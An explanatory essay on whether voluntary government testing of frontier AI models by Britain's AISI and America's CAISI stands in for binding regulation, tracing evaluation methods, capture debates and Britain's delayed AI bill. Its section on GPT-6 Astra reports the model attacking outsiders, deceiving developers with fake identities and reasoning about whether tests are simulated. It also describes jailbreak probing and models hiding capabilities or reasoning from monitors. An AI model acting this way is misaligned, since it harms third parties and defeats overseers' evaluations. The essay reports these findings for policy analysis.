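# Does government evaluation of AI models substitute for binding regulation of AI companies?

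## What government testers do and what binding rules do

In a government evaluation, a public body tests what an AI model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it behaves. Binding regulation places legal duties on AI companies that a public authority or a court can enforce. Several governments now carry out evaluations, often by agreement with the developers and without legal power over them. Critics think this testing gives governments a way to avoid passing rules. Defenders think it builds the knowledge and staff that rules will need, and a third group thinks testing is a better tool than binding rules.

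The dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are mostly large language models, networks trained on enormous quantities of text. They can answer questions, write software and, given the right tools, work through long tasks alone. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network, from the system that a company builds around it with an interface and safety filters. Testers need this distinction because a filter can hide what a model is able to do, and the same model may be used in many products with different filters.

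The public testing institutes date from November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed there to let agencies in ten countries and the EU test their next models before and after release, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Britain turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British government said from the start that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

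### One model's evaluation, step by step

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI published a summary of the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a new model.

AISI has no regulatory power, so it tests what developers choose to hand over. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it has reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements.

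The two sides then have to settle what kind of access the testers get, for which Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box access:** the tester sends the model questions and sees only the answers, much as a customer does.
- **Grey-box access:** the tester also gets a limited view of the inside, for example the scores the model gives to each possible next word.
- **White-box access:** the tester gets the weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

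Deeper access allows better tests, but it also carries more risk for the company, since anyone who stole the weights would have the model.

Testers also want things that this scale leaves out. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) asks for a "helpful only" version of each model, one without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, and for the ability to switch safeguards off and train the model further. It also asks for discussions with the developer's own evaluators and guarantees that the company will not log the tests, since a developer that has seen the questions could train for them.

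OpenAI's biology tests on Astra show why it matters that testers get the version without refusals. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory know-how, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. A tester with only the public version could not tell which score better reflected what the model knows.

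With Astra, AISI's staff could read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This is more than a customer sees but well short of white-box access. AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has little time to test a model before release, so it designs its tests, and even drafts its reports, before the model arrives. In 2024 it described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of work by outside experts or with human volunteers. AISI called this approach an ideal it had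 not yet reached.

*Cyber misuse.* Testers give a model hacking exercises in which it must find a hidden string of text inside a target computer. They also build simulated networks for it to attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network whose full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

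Some tests for biological and chemical misuse use question sets, with another language model marking the answers against experts' answers. Others use red teaming, in which specialists attack the model's safeguards directly. The Star describes four AISI staff who asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and, when it refused, used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The slowest method is the uplift study, in which testers compare a group attempting a harmless stand-in task with the model's help to a group attempting it with tools such as internet search.

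For Astra, the outside results on biology and hacking that OpenAI published came from private testers, the nonprofit SecureBio and the security company Irregular. AISI's part of the card covered *loss of control*, the risk that a model acts outside the limits people have set for it.

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. The connection was fake, and other language models generated everything Astra saw through it. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would leave the exercise and attack outsiders to solve it. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an unrelated open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

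Astra's chain of thought frequently raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, sometimes for correct reasons. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified the target as fake, the result is much weaker evidence about the real world. AISI made this point but also gave a reason not to dismiss the result. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model.

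AISI also examined how easily Astra might escape monitoring. It measured how hard a mathematics problem the model could solve without writing out any reasoning, because a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. Expressed as a length of time, the difficulty was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI was unable to complete the part of this work that would have tested Astra on long tasks with tools, and it noted that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

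AISI gives its findings privately to the developer, before the model's release if time allows. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times in an article republished by The Star. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. However, Inspect, the software AISI uses to run the tests, is open to anyone.

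What the public learns from testing, and when, varies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI's card for Astra, published on release day, described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more inclined to stay within the limits set for it, based on OpenAI's own tests. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the tests differ, but the card included only the favourable comparison on release day.

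AISI did not say whether OpenAI should release Astra. OpenAI's leadership made that decision on the recommendation of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

### Five powers that binding rules can give

A medicines regulator can obtain access and information, such as trial data; set a standard for the evidence a new drug must meet; require a fix, such as a change to the warnings on the packet; halt a release by keeping the drug off the market; and penalise a company, for example by fining it for concealing results. Most governments have no comparable system for AI. Astra's case gives an idea of what each of these powers would mean for a frontier model.

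If AISI had the power to obtain access and information, it could have insisted on a longer testing period and on documents about Astra's training. A public body with the power to set standards could specify, for instance, how often a model may attack outsiders in simulation before its developer must act. AISI has worked on capability thresholds of roughly this kind, but a threshold binds a company only if a law requires the company to follow it or the company has promised to. If a model failed the standard, a regulator with the power to require fixes could order changes and then test the model again. A regulator with the power to halt a release could have held Astra back until the unfinished tests were complete. Penalties, usually fines, give companies a reason to comply with these requirements.

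A law need not contain all five. One that only requires companies to publish a safety plan sets a standard, perhaps backed by a fine, but gives nobody the power to stop a release. A binding rule also need not involve government testers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them.

| Power | Does a purely voluntary tester have it? | What the tester can do instead |
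|---|---|---|
| Obtain access and information | No | Ask, and test what the developer offers |
| Set a standard | No | Propose thresholds and publish methods |
| Require a fix | No | Report the flaw and suggest a remedy |
| Halt a release | No | Warn the developer or the government |
| Penalise | No | Publish an unfavourable result |

Government testers can achieve a good deal when the developer cooperates, but two cases from 2026 show their limits. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its staff needed six hours to develop a single technique that defeated the safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic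 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A regulator with the legal power to require access could have insisted on seeing that model.

### Three senses of "substitute"

Whether testing substitutes for regulation depends on which of three things the word means.

**Functional substitution** occurs when testing alone achieves the safety that binding rules would. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before release, without a legal order.

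**Political substitution** occurs when the existence of testing makes binding rules less likely, later or weaker. For example, a minister might shelve an AI bill and tell parliament that the testing institute is already dealing with the issue.

**Legal substitution** occurs when taking part in testing counts as complying with a rule, or is the reason the rule is set aside. For example, a national law might excuse a developer from a state's audit requirement once a federal body has tested its model.

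These claims call for different evidence. The functional claim requires evidence about models and harms, namely which flaws the testers found, which of them the company repaired, and what the testers missed. The evidence on the legal claim is in the statute. The political claim is the hardest to settle because it depends on what legislators would have done had the institute never existed, which nobody can observe directly.

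Testing can therefore substitute for regulation in one sense but not in another. If a government had dropped a bill in September 2026 and cited AISI's work on Astra as its reason, testing would have substituted for the bill politically. But if the bill had included a power to halt releases, testing would not have substituted for it functionally, because OpenAI was free to release Astra whatever AISI found. The reverse is just as possible, since developers might fix every flaw that testers report and legislators, alarmed at how many there were, might pass a law anyway. Testing can also substitute legally without substituting functionally, because a statute that rewards a company for taking part in testing may reward it equally for a three-day test and a three-month one. In a country with no AI statute, and none on the way, the legal question does not arise, because there is no rule for testing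 to satisfy or displace, however much testing improves safety or affects a bill's prospects.

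## The arguments for displacement and for mutual support

A week before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He favoured innovation as a matter of principle, and he doubted that anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The government would "instead" learn to evaluate AI models itself, through a new testing institute. But the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper published in November, said that the first step was to understand what advanced AI could do, and that this would "then" inform the country's rules.

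Critics of voluntary testing think governments use it instead of binding regulation, while defenders think testing comes first and regulation follows. Some people agree with the critics that testing replaces regulation, but approve because they consider testing the better tool.

### How testing could displace law

The displacement argument holds that evaluation substitutes for regulation politically. Governments feel only limited pressure to legislate on AI, and a testing institute relieves some of it by giving ministers an action to point to. On this account, companies cooperate because providing access is less burdensome than legal duties would be. The institute depends on their goodwill, so it avoids criticising them or asking for powers over them. Each call for more evidence also postpones the rules again.

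*Safety first?* (2024), a post by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, makes part of the case that evaluation displaces regulation. It points out that most governments had not yet passed binding rules on advanced AI, and that several, including Britain's, had set up testing institutes instead.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, compare companies' safety measures, including evaluations, to backburning, in which firefighters set a controlled fire to stop a wildfire. The comparison holds only if a modest measure uses up political concern the way a controlled fire uses up fuel. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts the history of American drug law, which suggests otherwise. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to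 submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. That law did not end the demand for regulation, and Congress strengthened it in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. A weaker version of the premise is still plausible, because a modest measure can use up scarce parliamentary time even if it doesn't use up public concern.

Sunak's speech is good evidence that ministers do point to testing. He told the British people that they should have "peace of mind" about the protections his government was developing. Yew and Judge worry that an institute's job can shift in this way from making AI safe to persuading the public that companies' own safety work is enough. But Sunak was already reluctant to legislate before the institute existed, and neither of his reasons depended on it. Without an institute, Britain might have had neither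 a law nor testing. Having an institute also did not stop his government from conceding, by May 2024, that a credible regime would eventually need legislation, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted at the time.

Events in the summer of 2024 show most clearly what companies gain from the exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with the American testing institute before and after release. Haven (2024) observed in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full agreement was not public and that the press release named no consequences for ignoring a finding. Meanwhile, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required documentation and reviews from the largest developers. Large parts of the industry fought it hard, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

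Cost alone may not explain why companies offer access for evaluation but resist legal duties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recommend 15 measures, most of them legal duties to document and report. They argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly promised to do even the most burdensome of these. If so, companies save little by offering access instead of accepting modest duties, and their resistance probably has more to do with what might come later, such as lawsuits that use the documents or stricter rules that build on them. Some companies may even want a law. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might like their existing practices to become compulsory so that competitors have to pay for them too.

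### Capture and the need for goodwill

Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. By their definition, capture occurs when a policy harms the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms seek strict rules that keep newcomers out. In Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews in early 2024, however, most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all.

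In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. For instance, companies might promote their own safety practices as the default model for regulation. In nine interviews, experts named information management, in which companies withhold facts about their systems or release only the flattering ones. When testing is voluntary, the evaluator is exposed to both, because the company decides what the evaluator sees.

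Testers also depend on companies for access to future models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outside assessors may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize that access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly objects that independent evaluation in general relies on the goodwill of a few valuable companies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the concern about governments, since the close relationships that won the British and American institutes early access could also distort their oversight.

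These are claims about incentives, which testers do not always follow. AISI published its finding about Astra's simulated attacks less than a month after OpenAI had described the model as better aligned than its predecessor. Anthropic's refusal the same month to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 shows that a tester can lose access, though not that criticism was the cause. AISI's silence about legal powers is also weak evidence, because its founding document specified that it would "not determine government regulation", and British civil servants do not campaign publicly for new laws whatever they think of them.

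Researchers also disagree about how far industry has captured AI policy. Wei and colleagues cautioned against declaring American AI policy captured while the debate was still going on, and most of their interviewees did not think it had been. By contrast, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

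If testers depend on companies' goodwill for access, the obvious remedy is to make access compulsory. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight have partly relieved the pressure on auditors in other industries. Testers' dependence on companies is therefore a stronger argument for giving testers legal powers than for doing without testers.

### Evidence as a reason to wait

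Casper and colleagues make the fullest case that calls for evidence can delay rules. They print three passages without identifying details and invite readers to guess the sources. The passages come from 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. All three passages ask for better evidence before anyone acts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason when he vetoed the bill.

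They argue that waiting does not produce a neutral body of evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they catch openly prejudiced statements by a model more readily than subtle bias in its associations. And there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded on the tenth.

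Yew and Judge find the same pattern in how companies talk about testing. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and that the government should help it mature. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that science's immaturity as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies' safety frameworks rely on evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yew and Judge argue that companies treat tests as rigorous enough to justify self-regulation but too immature to justify law. The two claims are not strictly inconsistent, since a test may be good enough to guide a decision a company can quickly reverse and still be a poor basis for a fine.

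On the day Sunak made his version of the argument, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that it ignored a great deal of existing research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks (quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment*, 2023).

Casper and colleagues accept, though, that a lack of evidence can justify delaying some rules. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. The first of their 15 measures is a government institute that evaluates AI systems, so they support government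 evaluation but object to governments that stop there.

### What legislators can gain from testers

The case for public testing predates the institutes. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments knew too little about AI to govern it, and that private interests would exploit their ignorance by releasing harmful technology. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, then proposed making testing part of binding law. Their scheme has safety standards, reporting requirements that let the regulator see what companies are building, and enforcement, such as penalties or licences. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities, outside experts would check their work, and the results would determine whether the company could release the model freely, with safeguards or not at all.

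Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Anderljung's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Critics of industry influence may notice these ties, but Clark, Anderljung and the co-authors proposed more than voluntary testing. They called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough.

A more demanding law needs more from testers. *Certified Safe* proposes a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. A company would need permission to train any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for a legal release, and the company would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. Such a law could not work without reliable experiments,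 so the proposal's urgent recommendations include better evaluation techniques.

A lighter law can work without government evaluations. Legislators can use computing power or money to decide whom a duty covers, and Casper and colleagues think these may be the only workable measures until public agencies can evaluate risks well. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that thresholds based only on a model's characteristics may soon be obsolete, and suggests looking at developers whose total spending on computing has reached $100 million. Anyone with access to a developer's accounts could apply that threshold.

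Findings can also create the case for a law. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain AI, and that without some view into the companies, officials might not learn that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until after its release. It therefore recommends that the law require companies to report capabilities and incidents. In the drug case, members of Congress had favoured safety legislation for some time before 1937. A laboratory of the American Medical Association then identified the poison, but only after doctors had reported deaths, and the deaths got the law passed. An AI tester that finds a danger before anyone is hurt has a harder job persuading legislators than that laboratory did.

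The need for capable staff is the best-supported part of the case, because enforcement has been lax before. Grantmakers at a technology foundation, interviewed by Wei and colleagues, discussed the racially targeted housing advertisements that Facebook's platform had made possible. They said companies had broken rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand the technology. Britain's 2023 policy paper listed methods for verifying compliance among the tools its institute might build. Haven thought the American agreements would prepare that institute to carry out tests once standards had settled.

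Building such a staff is expensive. Haven reported that leading AI researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year in the private sector. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls that too little for reliable, systematic assessment. Safety regulators in established industries typically cost more than £100 million a year, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

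However, the staff need not work for a government institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Even where an institute exists, its staff may never become inspectors. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* identifies merit both in letting institutes concentrate on science and advise separate regulators, and in putting the expertise and regulatory powers in one agency.

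### When nobody has to act on a finding

Critics object that testing supports law only if testers publish what they find and someone has to act on it. Yew and Judge quote a press report that, for reasons of security and intellectual property, AISI often does not disclose its results or whether companies responded to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute goes further and says a testing regime is meaningful only if the law also gives someone the power to refuse approval.

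Secrecy most weakens the claim that findings build a case for rules. Journalists, opposition parties and courts cannot use a result they never see. A minister who reads a confidential report can draft a bill, but can just as easily ignore the report without anyone outside knowing. Secrecy does much less damage to the other two benefits. Staff learn as much from a confidential test as from a published one, and testers can publish their methods without their results, as AISI has done with its Inspect software. An institute that publishes few of its results can therefore make a future law easier to enforce, even if it does almost nothing to help get that law passed.

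A duty to act could also be weaker than a veto over releases. Casper and colleagues propose having developers write down their risks and precautions, and letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. Companies would then have a reason to act on a bad finding even if no regulator ordered them to. But no legal duty can correct a test that gives the wrong result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that if a model can conceal its capabilities from evaluators, mandatory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient.

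Supporters of voluntary company policies have faced a similar objection. In 2023 the nonprofit METR was advising on responsible scaling policies, in which a company states what level of AI capability it can handle safely and when it would have to stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR called these policies a first step and said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they were no substitute for regulation, but that he expected them to make effective regulation easier.

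### The case for testing in place of statute

Opponents of mandatory vetting make a similar claim. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argued in Lawfare (2026) that existing law already allowed a voluntary "kick the tires" period at CAISI. The James Madison Institute (2026), a free-market think tank in Florida, agreed that the administration did not need coercive authority, since CAISI was already testing models before release. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner (2026) called CAISI an early alert system and a way to have guardrails without licensing.

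One of their reasons is that rules quickly become outdated. Even people who want regulation accept this. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, wrote that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI. A testing institute can change its tests between one model and the next, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. To address this, Anderljung and colleagues propose keeping the technical detail out of the statute and leaving it to a standards process that can revise it rapidly.

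Rules can also slow useful products. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a central AI regulator as a chokepoint where every threatened group would lobby for protection. A profession might, for example, win a rule requiring a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with its members' work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that regulatory capture is most likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI.

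The critics' argument also counts against binding regulation. If AI companies can influence an institute that has no power, they have far more to gain from influencing a regulator that can hold back a competitor's product. This is a serious point, but the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed gave it little weight. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

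The James Madison Institute also warns that a government that can hold back a model can demand political concessions for its release, such as an explanation of why the model disagrees with federal policy. But that danger exists even without a statute on AI testing. Third Way reports that in June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) was calling the new federal framework "voluntary" in name only. A testing statute could at least state the grounds on which officials may hold back a model.

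The Ada Lovelace Institute wants statutory powers, but the problems it identifies with current evaluations support the argument that the science is too immature for binding regulation. Companies can train a model on the test questions. A small change to a product can undo the safety features that a tester examined. Laboratory tests also reveal little about how people will use the product. A law that required models to pass such tests could give unsafe models official certification. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into statute, but a much weaker reason not to require companies to give testers access or report incidents, because those duties are useful even if the tests are poor.

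Some opponents of regulation argue that safety oversight would make their country lose the lead in AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that a race without guardrails endangers everyone in it. His criticism does not apply to people who want voluntary testing to continue.

The difficulty with voluntary testing is that companies can stop taking part. Third Way objects that nobody would accept such an option in other industries that can threaten the public. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had asked for, although Haven found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June. Companies have several reasons to cooperate, including free expert advice, a good reputation, and the threat that governments will legislate or use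 existing powers if they refuse. If that threat is a major reason they cooperate, a government that rules out legislation weakens the voluntary testing it prefers.

### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Timing of law | Strength of law | Content of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing displaces law | Ministers cite the institute when they postpone bills, and go on doing so after it reports serious flaws | Few powers, with none to halt a release | Existing voluntary practice, perhaps with participation in testing counted as compliance |
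| Testing supports law | Bills follow once the institute has methods and findings | Stronger where testing is most advanced | The institute's methods and thresholds, with a legal right of access |
| Testing is better than law | Statutes passed early soon need delay or amendment | Heavy duties slow products without making them safer than voluntary testing does | Rules tied to particular tests go out of date |

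By itself, a delay in legislation is weak evidence that testing displaces regulation, because people who expect testing to support law also expect legislators to wait while the institute gains experience. Better evidence comes later, when the institute has reported something alarming and the government either drafts a bill based on the finding or again cites the institute as a reason not to legislate.

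Weak laws are also ambiguous evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest proposals for frontier AI in American states failed while more moderate ones passed. Displacement would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary lobbying in a country with no testing institute. The content of a law is better evidence. If a statute exempts companies that take part in voluntary testing, or gives the testers a right of access, the testing has shaped the law directly.

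The history of a single country cannot show what would have happened there without a government testing institute. Suppose a government opens an institute and passes no AI law for three years. Without the institute, it might have passed a strong law in the first year, or it might have had neither a law nor testing. A minister who cites the institute when shelving a bill provides better evidence of displacement, but the same minister might have found another excuse if the institute had not existed.

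Comparing countries does little to settle whether testing replaces law or goes together with it, because there are examples of both. Casper and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025. Britain and Canada fit the first view, since each had an institute and none of the other 14 measures on the survey's list. The European Union and South Korea fit the second, since each had an institute and had also adopted several of the other measures. China had enacted several measures before it had fully established an institute.

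A government's reasons for setting up an evaluation institute also affect whether it legislates, which makes the institute's own effect on legislation hard to isolate. A government that dislikes regulation may open one because the institute would not be a regulator, while a government that has just passed a law may open one to help enforce it. Survey experiments can avoid this problem on a small scale by telling only some respondents about a voluntary measure, but they measure opinions about law rather than what legislatures do.

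## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without a law

The institute that Sunak's government opened in November 2023 is a research organisation inside a government department. No act of Parliament created it, so ministers could rename or close it without a vote. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that only legislation could let it compel companies to hand over models.

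### The bill that Labour promised

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. About two weeks after winning, it repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, but the speech included no bill to achieve it. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would follow within a year. He said it would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and move AISI to arm's length from ministers.

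The Guardian later reported that ministers wanted a short bill, limited to large language models, that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. That requirement would have given the government access, the first of the five regulatory powers. The government never published a draft, so nobody outside government knows whether the bill would also have let officials act on a bad result.

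Under the plan, testing was the groundwork for law. A duty to submit models is useful only if a public body can test them, and Britain already had one in AISI. Otherwise, the bill would have had to set one up, making it longer and more expensive.

The government delayed the bill twice in 2025. In February the Guardian reported that ministers, who had meant to publish it before the end of 2024, were holding it back to align with Donald Trump's new administration. That month Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. Ministers feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They also wanted a broader bill that would settle how those companies may use copyrighted work, which the government had been disputing with the House of Lords for months.

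The short version of the bill would have affected a few developers, most of them American. Adding copyright meant that it also concerned musicians, authors, publishers and every company that trains a model on their work, and a compromise on testing could not settle those groups' disagreements.

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill. Two weeks earlier, the government had received a written parliamentary question about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government preferred to regulate nearly all AI "at the point of use", under the rules of the field in which people apply it. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks. Narayan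 added that AISI's role was to gather evidence on the risks and inform government decisions.

His answer covered the vast majority of AI but left out the few most powerful models, which the question was about and which Labour had promised to regulate. He could cite only the institute for those models.

Ministers also objected to the form of regulation. One told a parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the technology's likely direction, and preferred initiatives such as the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules. The minister's argument resembles Sunak's doubt in 2023 about writing laws for something nobody fully understood, although Labour had campaigned on the opposite position.

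### What companies handed over without a legal duty

AISI has built a substantial record through voluntary access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. They also say that it has recruited leading technical staff into government for less than private-sector pay, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Narayan told Computer Weekly that AISI tests leading systems with their developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". On this account, testing can substitute for regulation, at least for the flaws that testers find and companies agree to fix.

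The number of models AISI sees before release is harder to establish. In January 2026 the government refused to say which models it had tested. In June, however, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Both models were unavailable worldwide at the time. Another peer said that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Without a full list, nobody outside government can work out what share of major releases AISI tested, or whether companies show it only their safer models.

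Most of the known disputes therefore came to light through journalists and politicians. The first followed reports in 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given early access. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. No British law required the company to publish those details, so the signatories could only ask it to keep its commitments.

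Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access resumed after 17 days. The White House's request is a likelier explanation for Anthropic's refusal to submit Mythos 5.1 that month than any offence the company took at AISI's findings.

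British testing therefore depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as that of the companies. A British statute would have only partly reduced this dependence. If British law had required Anthropic to submit the model and the American government had asked it not to, the company, which is based in San Francisco, would probably have followed the American request. Britain could then have barred the model from its market, which a voluntary tester cannot do, but that would have hurt British customers as well as Anthropic.

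AISI has also been slow to answer to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Its staff did appear before the committee on 13 October. The delay may have been just poor administration, but it came while the committee was trying to finish an inquiry into AI. Because AISI publishes only some of its results, MPs have few other ways to learn what it has found.

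### The committee's ten gaps

Parliament's interest grew after a series of AI incidents in the summer of 2026. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. The appointment shows how closely British AI policy and the industry are connected, but it came more than a year after the bill was first delayed, so it cannot explain that delay.

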